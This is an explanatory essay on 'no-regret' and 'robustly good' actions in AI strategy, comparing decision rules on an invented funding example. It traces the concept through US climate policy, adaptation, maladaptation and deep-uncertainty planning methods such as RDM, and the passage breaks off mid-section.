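# No-regret and robustly good actions in AI strategy

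## What "no-regret" and "robustly good" mean

People who write artificial intelligence (AI) policy or fund AI safety research disagree about basic questions. Some expect AI systems to match human experts at most intellectual work within a few years, while others expect that to take decades. Some worry mainly that people will lose control of such systems, some that criminals or governments will misuse them, and some that measures against either danger will give too much power to a few regulators and companies. They all have to decide what to do now, because legislatures and funders set budgets whether or not these disagreements are resolved. A natural approach is to look for actions that turn out well whoever is right, which strategists call "no-regret" or "robustly good". The two phrases cover several ideas, which can recommend opposite choices.

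A no-regret action is one whose benefits exceed its costs, compared with not taking it, in every scenario considered. The term comes from climate policy. *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), a guide from the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), gives the example of repairing leaking water pipes, which saves a water company more than it costs in today's climate and saves even more if droughts become common. A low-regret action costs little but may turn out to be unneeded. UKCIP's examples include spare drainage and ventilation capacity in new developments, which costs the developer a little extra now and is useful mainly if the climate changes as projected.

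Decision theorists use "regret" more narrowly, to mean the gap between what an action yields in a scenario and what the best available action would have yielded. An action can therefore produce a gain and still have a large regret if a much better action was available. In computer science, "no-regret learning" refers to algorithms that make the same kind of choice repeatedly and perform about as well, on average, as the best single fixed choice would have. This meaning has little to do with choosing a policy once.

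All this would matter less if planners could agree on the probability of each scenario and take the action with the best average result. They cannot do this under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model of the system or the probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. AI policy has all of these problems. People dispute whether AI systems that help to build their successors would speed up progress sharply (the model), when that might happen (the probabilities), and how much present freedom or growth is worth giving up for safety later (the values). Such disputes need not come from missing data. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), which compares ways to score plans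 for water supply and flood protection, counts disagreement among well-informed parties as deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods designed for this situation could repair the breakdown in communication between experts, decision-makers and the public.

Sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm, especially weakens a claim that the action is no-regret. A funder who believes that a training course will help, but doesn't know whether it will help a little or a lot, can go ahead. But if the funder suspects that the course may do more harm than good, a cautious estimate of the size of the benefit does not solve the problem.

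### One budget and two actions

Suppose a foundation can fund only one project. Action A is a course that teaches civil servants how AI systems work. Action B is a secure centre for testing the most capable systems before release. The foundation considers three scenarios: powerful AI arrives within five years, it arrives within twenty, or it does not arrive this century. The numbers below are invented. Each is the benefit minus the cost, in arbitrary units, with the regret in brackets.

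| | Scenario 1: within 5 years | Scenario 2: within 20 years | Scenario 3: not this century | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A (course) | +2 (8) | +1 (5) | +1 (0) | +1 | 8 |
| Action B (testing centre) | +10 (0) | +6 (0) | −1 (2) | −1 | 2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 (10) | 0 (6) | 0 (1) | 0 | 10 |

If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in scenario s, the regret of a in s is the highest payoff any available action yields in s, minus u(a, s). In scenario 1 the highest payoff is +10, so A, which yields +2, has a regret of 8. In scenario 3 the highest payoff is A's +1, so B, which yields -1, has a regret of 2.

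Action A is no-regret by the climate planners' definition because it beats doing nothing in all three columns. But it can have a regret of 8, four times B's largest regret. B fails the climate planners' test because it scores −1 in one column, though it fits the description of a low-regret action fairly well. To have no regret in the decision theorists' sense, an action would have to be the best choice in every scenario, and none of the foundation's actions is.

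Four rules for choosing are in play here, and people who say "robust" may have any of them in mind:

- Positive in every scenario. The foundation keeps any action for which u(a, s) is above the payoff of doing nothing in every s. Only A qualifies.
- Best worst case, or maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950. The foundation looks at the lowest payoff of each action and takes the action whose lowest payoff is highest. A wins with +1.
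- Smallest maximum regret, or minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The foundation looks at the largest regret of each action and takes the action for which that number is smallest. B wins with 2.
- Good enough in most scenarios, a rule that goes back to Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s on "satisficing", the search for an acceptable option in place of the best one. The foundation sets a threshold and counts the scenarios in which each action reaches it. With a threshold of +1, A passes in all three and B in two. With a threshold of +2, A passes in one and B still in two.

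The modest course ranks first under two of the rules and the testing centre under one. The result under the last rule depends on the threshold the foundation sets. All the rules use the same nine payoffs, so the different results don't come from a disagreement about facts.

McPhail and colleagues explain such reversals by splitting each rule into three steps. The planner first chooses what to measure, which can be the payoff itself, the regret, or only whether the payoff is acceptable. The planner then chooses which scenarios to consider, either all of them or just the worst, and finally combines the results into one score. Maximin and minimax regret both consider only the worst case, and McPhail and colleagues place both at the most risk-averse end of their scale. But maximin measures payoff and minimax regret measures regret, so a planner who fears losses and one who fears missed chances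 can choose differently even if they are equally cautious. In the example, the lowest payoffs are in scenario 3, where B loses money, while A's largest regret is in scenario 1, where the foundation has spent its only grant on a course and has no testing centre.

The rules can disagree only because A does better than B in some columns and worse in others. Had B beaten A in all three columns, none of the four rules would have favoured A. McPhail and colleagues make the same point about water and flood plans, where rankings are stable if one option consistently outperforms another and unstable otherwise. They advise choosing a rule based on what failure would mean. A pass mark suits a city that must not run out of water, while regret is the better measure when the concern is overspending on reservoirs that turn out to be unnecessary. It is not obvious which case AI resembles. Someone who expects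 a catastrophe below a certain level of precaution will want a pass mark, while someone who expects a long series of moderate harms has more reason to consider regret.

Unlike the others, the "positive in every scenario" rule also has the weakness of sorting actions into two groups without ranking them within each group. An action worth +1 in every scenario and an action worth +50 in every scenario are both no-regret. The rule is reasonable for listing acceptable measures, but it is a poor guide to dividing a limited budget among them.

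Rough probabilities can sometimes settle a choice that the rules cannot. In the example, B has the higher expected payoff if the chance of scenario 3 is below about 71 per cent, however the rest is split between scenarios 1 and 2, and A has the higher expected payoff if that chance is above 80 per cent. Two people who disagree strongly about dates, but both think powerful AI is more likely than not to arrive this century, might still agree on B. People usually know something even under deep uncertainty, and a planner who goes straight to a rule without probabilities discards that partial knowledge.

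The result also depends on the single budget. If the foundation could afford both projects, and neither affected the other, the pair would yield +12, +7 and 0. The regret of 8 from choosing A alone would disappear, because the foundation would not have given up B. Much of the appeal of no-regret measures comes from small, cheap cases like the leaking pipes, where doing one thing hardly prevents doing another. In *Adaptation in the UK*, a brief on planning for climate change, Ranger, Millner and colleagues (2010) call an option no-regrets if it brings benefits under any climate scenario and does not reduce the flexibility to cope later. They acknowledge in a footnote that such an option may still involve regrets about cost or about other investments forgone.

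### What the label depends on

Whether an action counts as no-regret depends on the list of scenarios. If the foundation removes scenario 3 as too unlikely, B is positive in every remaining scenario and counts as no-regret. If it adds a scenario in which AI companies write the course material and officials come away too trusting of them, A may be negative there and no longer qualify. Adding scenarios can disqualify actions but can't make new ones qualify. A long list of no-regret actions may therefore mean that the actions are good, or that few scenarios were considered.

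Minimax regret also depends on which options are compared. Suppose someone proposes action C, which yields −5, −5 and +12. The best result in scenario 3 is now +12, so the largest regret rises to 11 for A and 13 for B, while C's is 15. The rule now favours A over B, although nothing about A or B has changed and C ranks last. Anyone who defends a policy as the one with the least regret should say which alternatives were considered.

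The choice of baseline, which is what would happen without the action, can also change the verdict. Doing nothing scores 0 in the example only because the table measures the other options against it. Suppose that A's +1 in scenario 2 consists of a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2. If government departments would have trained their staff in that scenario anyway, the course adds nothing, and the foundation has lost 2. Climate economists disagreed over this issue. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defined no-regrets options as cuts in emissions with negative net costs. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* (2001) explains that whether an analyst finds any depends on how efficient the economy is in the baseline. Studies that examined technologies sector by sector mostly assumed that firms were wasting energy, so some cuts would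 pay for themselves. Models that assumed an efficient economy from the start could find no such cuts, because any reduction had to come at the expense of something else. Similarly, anyone who claims that better security at AI companies would pay for itself has to explain why the companies have not already bought it, such as missing information or a harm that falls on others.

That IPCC definition is also stricter because, by convention, it did not count avoided damage from climate change as a benefit. A no-regrets option therefore had to be worth its cost even to someone who did not care about the climate. Few AI measures would pass a similar test that excluded any AI danger they avert. An AI strategist who calls a measure no-regret may be making this strong claim or the weaker claim that the measure does some good on every account of the danger, so it is worth checking which.

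Whether an option is no-regret also depends on whose costs are counted. An option can have a negative net cost for society as a whole and a positive one for the firm that must carry it out. UKCIP makes the same point about land-use measures, which can be a gain or a loss depending on one's perspective. A's +1 in scenario 3 might combine a gain of 3 for the public with a loss of 2 for the departments that release staff for the course, in which case A would not be no-regret for those departments. Analysts also tend to omit costs. The IPCC (2007) observed that studies had used the no-regret concept in different ways and had usually left out some side effects and some implementation costs. An action that looks positive in every scenario may not be once these are included, particularly if its margin is as small as +1.

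Some authors add conditions to the definition to meet these problems. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, excludes actions that involve hard trade-offs with other policy aims. The Coastal Wiki entry *No-regret measures* excludes actions that lock in later choices. Its example is a sea wall that encourages people to build behind it, which leaves more of them exposed to a future flood. This is a case of maladaptation, a measure against climate risk that raises or shifts the risk. In 2001 the IPCC considered a condition of this kind, that a no-regrets policy should not rule out even better outcomes, but reported that the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted it. The extra conditions bring the label closer to what the words suggest. However, fewer actions then qualify, and planners must know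 a good deal about the later choices that an action might close off.

### Robust across what

"Robustly good" is a looser term than "no-regret". An action is robustly good if people can expect it to do more good than harm across some range of possibilities, and the claim means little until the speaker names the range. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible scenarios, judged by the values of all the parties. Their work led to robust decision making (RDM), a method that tests candidate plans in many simulated futures. Because their definition compares a strategy with its alternatives, it is closer to requiring small regret than to requiring a positive result in every scenario. Action A, the no-regret action in the example, would be hard to call robust by this definition.

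Claims about AI policy refer to at least five different ranges, and an action can hold up across one of them and fail across another:

- Scenarios: the action does more good than harm whether, for instance, powerful AI arrives soon or late.
- Worldviews: people with different connected sets of beliefs about how AI will develop, and about what the main dangers are, each have reason to favour the action.
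- Values: the action comes out well whether one cares most about liberty, equality, present welfare or the distant future.
- Quality of execution: the action still does more good than harm if an understaffed agency carries it out or a legislature waters it down.
- Considerations nobody has thought of: the action stays good even if someone later finds a crucial consideration, meaning a fact or argument that would reverse the judgement on it. Nobody can check this by adding columns to a table, since the difficulty is unawareness, not having thought of some of the outcomes or considerations that bear on the decision.

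## No-regret options in climate policy, 1989 to 2025

AI strategists took the no-regret idea from climate policy, where governments have acted on it for more than three decades. Governments applied it first to cutting greenhouse gas emissions and later to adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change. The emissions measures that appeared to cost nothing did not together achieve the promised result. An adaptation measure that helps people today can also change where and how they live, leaving them more exposed to the effects of climate change later.

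### The Bush and Clinton plans

In January 1989 James Baker, the new US secretary of state, told delegates from more than 40 countries that they should probably not wait for scientists to resolve every uncertainty about global warming. He called for immediate attention to energy conservation, reforestation and emissions of harmful chemicals. *40-Nation Environmental Panel* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that he also said the first steps should make sense on their own merits. Saving energy, the usual example, would reduce carbon dioxide emissions, but it would also reduce dependence on foreign oil and help the balance of trade, so the country would gain even if the warming proved mild. Bert Bolin, the Swedish chairman of the IPCC, warned at the same meeting that efficiency would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the world's energy, and governments would still have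 to decide whether to replace them.

The IPCC soon took a similar line. Its *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III (Formulation of Response Strategies)* (1990) advises governments to begin with measures that they can justify immediately, despite the uncertainty. Its short-term list consists of measures with other benefits, such as better forest management, disaster preparedness and the phasing out of chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that trap heat and also destroy the ozone layer. It also tells governments to prepare for more intensive action later through research, new technology and a review of energy, transport and coastal planning. The summary notes that nobody had yet assessed the costs and benefits in detail, so the claim that these measures were worth taking anyway was plausible but had little cost-benefit analysis to support it.

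President George H. W. Bush's administration made the no-regrets idea part of its position in climate negotiations. In 1990 Bush promised an IPCC meeting "aggressive and thoughtful action" but insisted that it fit with economic growth and free markets, and environmental groups attacked the speech, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Ties Action on Environment to Economics* (1990). C. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, and David Rivkin named the approach in the title of their 1991 *Foreign Policy* article, "A 'No Regrets' Environmental Policy". *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), by Hecht and Tirpak of the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists three principles that the United States brought to the talks on the UN climate convention: governments should adopt no-regrets policies, meaning those useful in their own right; they should count all greenhouse gases, not only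 carbon dioxide; and any targets should be non-binding.

The administration published its National Action Plan for Global Climate Change in December 1992. *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett, 2008), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the criteria behind the plan, which came from the IPCC. A measure should be beneficial for reasons other than climate change and justifiable in its own right. It should be cost-effective, preferably by using markets, and serve several social, economic and environmental purposes. It should be introduced in phases, so that governments can change it as they learn more. It should also be compatible with economic growth and sustainable development, be practical to administer and enforce, and respect the differing obligations and needs of industrialised and developing countries.

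The plan met the first of these criteria thoroughly. Parker and Blodgett describe it as a compendium of research and existing or planned programmes, most of which were mainly intended to save energy or reduce air pollution, with any climate benefit as a bonus. The measures included Green Lights, a voluntary programme for efficient lighting, and landfill rules that would also reduce methane. Officials expected the landfill rules to supply between a fifth and a quarter of the total cut. But the plan did little to follow the IPCC's advice to act in phases, with more intensive action later. According to its own text, it did not try to identify or recommend any additional measures. Baker had presented no-regret measures as initial steps, but the plan contained nothing else apart from research.

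The administration projected that US emissions would rise by 1.4 to 6 per cent from 1990 to 2000, compared with 13 per cent without new measures. They rose by about 14 per cent.

The measures may still have reduced emissions, because the business-as-usual forecast may itself have been too low. The reasons for the shortfall are clearer for the next plan, which President Bill Clinton's administration issued in October 1993. Its explicit goal was to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and it contained nearly 50 programmes, most of them voluntary. Parker and Blodgett call it "industrial strength" no regrets. An early commentary, Resources for the Future's *The US Climate Change Action Plan*, found several of the plan's assumptions questionable. In 1997 the administration cut its estimate of the programmes' savings in 2000 from 109 million to 76 million tonnes of carbon equivalent, and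 raised its forecast of what emissions would have been without them by 157 million tonnes. It now expected emissions in 2000 to be 188 million tonnes, or 13 per cent, above the 1990 level.

Those revisions add up to 190 million tonnes, nearly the whole gap. About five-sixths of that came from the higher baseline and one-sixth from programmes that saved less than expected. Even if the programmes had delivered the full 109 million tonnes, emissions would have ended up roughly 11 per cent above their 1990 level. The administration blamed unexpected economic growth and a Congress that had not fully funded the programmes. On these numbers, growth, or whatever else raised the baseline, mattered far more than the missing funding. The programmes may well have been worth having, but a no-regret test only helps a government decide which measures to accept. It doesn't show whether those measures are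 enough to meet a given target, and it gives no reason to add more when the target becomes harder to meet.

Bush's officials seem to have understood this. In April 1992 the administration released an analysis indicating that existing programmes would bring emissions close to their 1990 level. Environmental groups and other governments assumed that the United States could now accept a binding target, since it would apparently get most of the way there at little cost. Hecht and Tirpak report that senior White House officials still refused, because they feared that population growth, fuel prices or economic growth would push emissions towards the top of the projected range and that a binding target would then force the country into expensive policies. They were right to doubt the forecast. The administration was thus willing to take the no-regret measures but not to rely on them to meet a binding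 target.

The approach continued after both plans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set mandatory limits for developed countries, but the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the country's economy. In 2002 President George W. Bush set a voluntary goal of reducing emissions per unit of economic output by 18 per cent in ten years. His administration expected three-quarters of that reduction to happen anyway, and projected that total emissions in 2010 would be 28 per cent above their 1990 level.

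### Why free savings might not exist

A dispute over whether cutting emissions costs money or saves it lay behind these plans. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 1990 that switching to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. A year later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, argued that the country could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 30 per cent within 25 years at minimal cost. *Profitably Stabilizing Climate* (1992), an editorial from the Rocky Mountain Institute, an American energy research group, argued that the economists had "the amount about right but the sign wrong". It estimated that the United States would save around $200 billion a year by cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent, a target proposed at a 1988 conference in Toronto.

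The two sides used different evidence. Economists inferred the cost of saving energy from how much less of it people had bought when prices rose. RMI objected that the most efficient techniques had not existed then, so economists could not infer their savings from past behaviour. Engineers and efficiency advocates instead compared the price of a better lamp or furnace with the energy it should save over its life, and found large profits. Economists replied with an awkward question about why homeowners had not already insulated their houses if doing so would save them more than it cost.

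One explanation for why many houses have poor insulation is that something stops people from making a good investment. For instance, a landlord would have to pay for the insulation but the tenant pays the heating bill, a family can't borrow the money, or owners don't know how much they could save. A government programme that removes the obstacle can then leave everyone better off, which justifies the no-regret label. The other explanation is that the investment is worse than it looks, because the calculation leaves out the owner's time and trouble or overstates the savings. In that case, a programme that pays for insulation only transfers the loss to taxpayers. To tell which explanation applies, researchers have to measure what happens when people do insulate.

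Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, ran such a test with about 30,000 households in Michigan. They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy-efficiency programme in the United States, which pays for insulation and similar work in low-income homes. Because households that apply may differ from those that don't, the economists encouraged and helped a randomly chosen group to apply. They then used the resulting difference in take-up to isolate the effect of the work on energy use.

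Each dollar spent on the work saved about 50 cents of energy, whereas the engineering models behind the programme had predicted more than $1.50. The economists found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, which suggests that the shortfall did not arise because families chose warmer homes over lower bills. Even counting the benefits to society from lower emissions, the average return was about -7.8 per cent a year.

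This result undermines the kind of evidence on which many no-regret claims relied. Home insulation was one of climate policy's clearest examples of a no-regret measure, and the prediction that it would pay for itself came from a model that nobody had tested in this way. But the study covered only one programme for poor families in one state, and it doesn't settle whether appliance standards or efficient lighting pay for themselves.

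### Adapting to an unknown climate

Planners who prepare for climate change can't ask whether a flood defence would be worth building if they ignored the damage it prevents, because preventing damage is its purpose. So they have used the no-regret label in other ways. *Climate adaptation heuristics and the science/policy divide* (Preston, Mustelin and Maloney, 2015) points out that some writers use it for an action with co-benefits, which deals with present hazards and is also useful for other reasons. Others use it for an action that brings net benefits under all future climate scenarios.

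An action can meet one definition and fail the other. A new city park cools the streets around it and gives people somewhere to walk, but it may be worth less than the housing it displaces if summers hardly change. A stronger barrier for a port that already floods every few years might pay for itself in every climate scenario but have no other benefits. A grant programme that accepts "no-regret projects" without defining the term could fund either one.

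The economist Stéphane Hallegatte tried to work out what a planner should do when no single forecast is good enough to design for. Water systems can last up to 200 years and buildings for centuries, so engineers have to design them now for a climate they will not live to see. Hallegatte's lecture slides *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* (2010) use the example of Paris, which by 2070 may have the present climate of Bordeaux or that of Cordoba in southern Spain, depending on the model. Designing a building for Cordoba's climate is no harder than designing one for Paris's, but it is harder to design one that works in both.

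Hallegatte considers what Paris could do between 2010 and 2025, when better information arrives. The city could provide air conditioning for vulnerable residents and otherwise wait, or it could start to change its building rules, retrofit old buildings and alter its urban plan. The better choice depends on the future climate. If it is like that of Bordeaux, waiting does little harm and acting early wastes part of the investment. If it is like that of Cordoba, waiting leads to air conditioning everywhere, high energy costs and expensive retrofitting, while a city that acted early suffers only limited damage.

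Hallegatte (2009), in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, examines five approaches for such cases. The examples here come from his slides.

- No-regret strategies yield benefits even without climate change. Most measures to reduce disaster risk belong here, as do better building standards.
- Reversible and flexible options let a planner change course. A city that forbids building on a flood plain can lift the ban in ten years if the danger proves small, but it can hardly remove a neighbourhood.
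- Safety margins are extra capacity bought at the time of construction. Copenhagen's drains are the example. A larger pipe costs little more while the trench is open, and replacing a pipe that turns out to be too small means digging up the street again.
- Soft strategies use institutions and finance in place of concrete, such as early warning, evacuation plans and insurance instead of sea walls.
- Shorter time horizons reduce the period for which a planner has to guess. In places exposed to hurricanes this might mean cheaper houses with shorter lives, although Hallegatte puts a question mark after the idea of building strong there, and leaves it open.

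Only the first of these is a no-regret strategy in Hallegatte's scheme. The oversized drain is a low-regret action, and a ban on building costs landowners something from the first day. Hallegatte's standard is also looser than the definition that covers all scenarios. On his slides, a no-regret strategy must bring benefits without climate change and in most climate scenarios, so it could still do badly in a few.

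Even no-regret measures can have side effects. Hallegatte counts better building standards among them, but he also notes that stricter standards in Paris would involve trade-offs. They would save energy and protect people from heat, but would also raise construction costs and rents, making it harder for households with modest incomes to get a home. He recommends judging such measures on several criteria and involving the people they affect.

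He also finds that many measures against flooding in Mumbai are no-regret, and that adaptation could reduce the direct losses from a severe flood below their present level. This raises the question economists asked about insulation, which is why nobody has done it already. His possible explanations are poor access to capital, divided institutions, and a lack of political will or economic weight behind the people at risk. About half the city's population lived in slums, often without legal title to the land. If the last explanation is right, the measures would benefit people who can't pay for them or make the authorities pay. Calling the measures no-regret would not get them adopted in that case, because doubt about the benefits was not the obstacle.

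### How often anyone objected

By this time the phrase was very common in writing about adaptation. Preston, Mustelin and Maloney tried to measure how critically authors used it. They treated "no regrets" as one of eight heuristics, or rules of thumb, that shape thinking about adaptation. For each heuristic, they searched Google Scholar for documents from 2003 to 2012 and judged whether the passage containing the search phrase endorsed the idea, criticised it or did neither. They found 108 documents for "no regrets" and related terms such as "low regrets" and "win-win". Of these, 71 endorsed the idea and 3 criticised it.

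The remaining 34 were neutral, a category that included plain definitions and false hits from the search. The method is limited because it counts an author who praises no-regret measures in one sentence and qualifies the praise ten pages later as an endorser, and because the search phrases came from documents the researchers already considered typical. Criticism was also rare in the 152 documents on the claim that adaptation is a new problem, of which 126 endorsed the claim and 2 were critical. The count measures what authors wrote, not whether the measures worked. Still, 3 critical passages out of 108 is very few for a term whose users disagreed about its meaning.

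Preston and colleagues note that writers who recommend no-regret measures rarely say whose regret they have in mind, and tend to assume that everyone affected will agree the measure is a good one. These writers also overlook opportunity costs, the other uses of the money. More seriously, such measures are cautious by nature and may be too small for the changes ahead. People who have taken one protective step often lose interest in taking another, which psychologists call single-action bias. A city that improves its storm warnings may then put off the harder decision about moving people away from the shore. Preston and colleagues still encourage planners to take no-regret measures, but they object to stopping there or advising a first step without naming the next one.

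### When protection raises the risk

A stronger criticism is that some measures that look no-regret do harm. *The dynamics of vulnerability* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2015) reviewed more than 150 works on natural hazards and adaptation and explained why helping a society cope with today's floods and droughts may not help it cope with tomorrow's, as many planners had assumed it would. Vulnerability changes over time, partly in response to the protection itself. For example, a farmer whose irrigation is enough for ordinary dry years may therefore plant a crop that needs more water, which a long drought will kill.

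The best-known case is the levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it. Like the sea wall described in the Coastal Wiki, a levee encourages people to build on the land it protects. The geographer Gilbert White was already studying this effect in the United States in the 1940s.

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. The expected yearly damage is p × N × L, where p is the chance each year that a flood reaches the houses, N is the number of houses and L is the damage to each. A town has 100 houses by the river, and a flood does $100,000 of damage to each. Without a levee, floods reach them one year in twenty, so the expected damage is $500,000 a year. A levee that costs $150,000 a year reduces the chance to one in a hundred. In a wetter climate, the chance rises to one in ten without the levee and one in forty with it. The table gives the yearly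 total of expected damage and levee costs.

| | Present climate | Wetter climate |
|---|---|---|
| No levee, 100 houses | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Levee, still 100 houses | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Levee, 600 houses | $750,000 | $1,650,000 |

If the number of houses stays at 100, the levee is an ideal no-regret measure. It saves the town $250,000 a year in the present climate and $600,000 in the wetter one, so climate change strengthens the case for it. But if the levee attracts another 500 houses, it leaves the town $250,000 a year worse off in the present climate and $650,000 worse off in the wetter one, so climate change makes it a worse choice. The levee breaks even at about 350 houses in the present climate and 340 in the wetter one. With 600 houses behind it, a single flood that overtops it would do $60 million of damage, compared with $10 million with 100 houses.

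The example leaves out what the new houses are worth to the people who live in them. The extra building could be worth its risk if the riverside is a much better place to live than the alternatives, but most of the added damage brings no benefit in return if the families could have built just as well on higher ground. An analyst who counts neither the new houses nor their value will get the wrong answer in either case, and may not notice because the original calculation was correct for the town as it stood.

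A rule against building behind the levee would keep the town in the second row of the table. The no-regret measure in this example is therefore the levee together with the rule. Its benefits depend on every later town council keeping the rule, which is much less certain than the levee's height. Adding more climate scenarios to the analysis doesn't help, because the levee passes in all of them unless the analysis also considers how people will respond to it.

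### Maladaptation and the case for a first step

Researchers call a levee that raises losses a case of maladaptation, and by the 2020s they no longer treated such cases as rare exceptions. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2023: Synthesis Report* finds increased evidence of maladaptation in various sectors and regions, and says it especially harms marginalised and vulnerable groups. One reason is that protection often moves a hazard elsewhere. An embankment on one side of a river can send more water to the other side, where the land is cheaper and the people have less influence.

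Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, argue that planners should stop sorting measures into good and bad. They place each measure on a scale using six criteria: its effects on ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, a society's capacity for deeper change, low-income people, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. The same kind of project can be rated differently depending on who carries it out and for whom. This test is more demanding than asking whether benefits exceed costs in every climate scenario, and it requires judgements about fairness that people will dispute. It would count the flooding that a town's embankment causes for its neighbours, which a cost-benefit total for that town alone would miss.

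It still makes sense to fix leaking pipes and provide storm warnings. Defenders of low-regret measures have always presented them as a place to begin. A 2012 IPCC report on extreme events called them starting points for dealing with trends in exposure and vulnerability, and in a poor country where ordinary storms already kill people, better warnings help from the first bad season. The United Nations Environment Programme (2025) estimated in *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* that developing countries will need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, about twelve times the international public finance they received for it in 2023. Governments this short of money have good reason to start with measures that bring benefits soon and don't depend on a forecast.

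The defence is persuasive for measures that leave later choices open, but much weaker for those that draw people and investment into areas exposed to a larger hazard. Early warnings and spare drainage belong mostly to the first group, while levees and sea walls need an accompanying land-use rule. The defence also depends on someone taking the next step. The American emissions plans of the 1990s did not provide for that, and single-action bias makes it less likely. Planners who use adaptive pathways try to address this problem by specifying the later steps at the start, along with the conditions that would trigger each one.

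## Planning methods for deep uncertainty, 1993 to 2023

A planner who takes a modest first step needs to know when that step is no longer enough and what to do next. From the early 1990s, researchers in the United States and the Netherlands developed procedures for working this out. Planners use some of them to search for the conditions under which a plan fails, and others to prepare the next measure before the current one stops working.

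### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed one of the earliest of these procedures for the US Army. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which became a poor guide once the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from an organisation's existing assumptions. Planners list the ones that would force a significant change of plan if false, then look for plausible events that could make each one false within the planning period.

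The Army had assumed, among other things, that it would keep a large force in Europe. This assumption could fail if Europe were overrun, the Europeans asked the troops to leave, American voters wanted them home, or the Soviet threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, though Dewar and colleagues admit that planners would not have picked this as the most plausible change. They therefore advise against discarding unlikely events too early.

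For each vulnerable assumption, the planners define two kinds of action. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if the organisation would welcome that. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. The planners also choose signposts, which Dewar and colleagues define as events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability. Later planners usually call the quantity they watch the signpost and the value at which they act the trigger.

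In the 1980s, for example, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, assuming that gas prices would hold. European countries had an informal agreement to buy no more than 35 per cent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would bring prices down. Shell's planners looked for people who might lead a Soviet reform movement and identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, among others. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

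Few signposts are that clear. The Army's planners also considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and tried to identify signs that it was coming. Dewar and colleagues conclude that even UN intervention in all seven of the next conflicts would not be conclusive. New weapons are easier to watch for, because an army usually demonstrates a system before it can field it. But the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War came as a surprise, and Dewar and colleagues take this as a reason to start some hedging actions without waiting for a signpost.

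They acknowledge that they lack evidence that the method works, and write that following a single plan over time could not provide it unless a competing plan ran alongside. They call the method a success because Army planners found it useful. This is a weak test, since planners may also find an ineffective procedure useful if it reassures them.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Assumption-based planning relies on people to imagine how a plan could fail, whereas robust decision making (RDM) uses computer simulation to search for failures more systematically. Analysts normally use a model to forecast the most likely future and then look for the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents RDM as an alternative for when no such forecast is good enough. RAND had already tried the approach in its 2003 book on long-term policy,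 using a simulation called Wonderland to study sustainable development.

Suppose a city has to choose a water plan for the next 50 years. The analysis has five steps.

1. The analysts and the people affected list four things: what the city can't control, such as rainfall and population growth; what it can do, such as building a reservoir or repairing leaks; how these together produce results, which becomes the simulation model; and how they will judge the results, for instance by cost and by the share of years in which supply meets demand.
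2. The analysts run each candidate plan through many futures. A future is one combination of values for all the uncertainties. Three uncertainties with ten possible values each make 1,000 futures, and six make a million, so analysts often run only a sample. They do not yet say how likely any future is.
3. They calculate the regret of each plan in each future, R(p, f) = max U(p′, f) − U(p, f), where U(p, f) is the value of plan p in future f and the maximum is over all the plans p′.
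4. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails, which may mean a high regret or a missed target.
5. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again, or compare it with a plan that fails under different ones.

Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, a profile of one of the method's developers, gives the number of simulated futures as thousands or millions. Nobody can read that many results, so in the fourth step a computer looks for a short description that covers most of the failures. Suppose the city's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The program may find that demand grew by more than 2 per cent a year and rainfall fell by more than 10 per cent in 180 futures, and that the plan failed in 150 of those. That description covers 75 per cent of the failures, and the plan fails in about 83 per cent of the futures that fit it. The council can discuss fast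 growth and low rainfall much more easily than a list of 200 simulation runs.

The council considers probabilities only after this step, when it has to decide whether fast growth and low rainfall are likely enough to justify paying for a different plan. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on that.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used a simple model of a lake to compare robust choices with optimal and precautionary ones. A town beside the lake wants economic development, which adds phosphorus to the water. Above some level of phosphorus, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way. Nobody knows what that level is, and the townspeople disagree about it.

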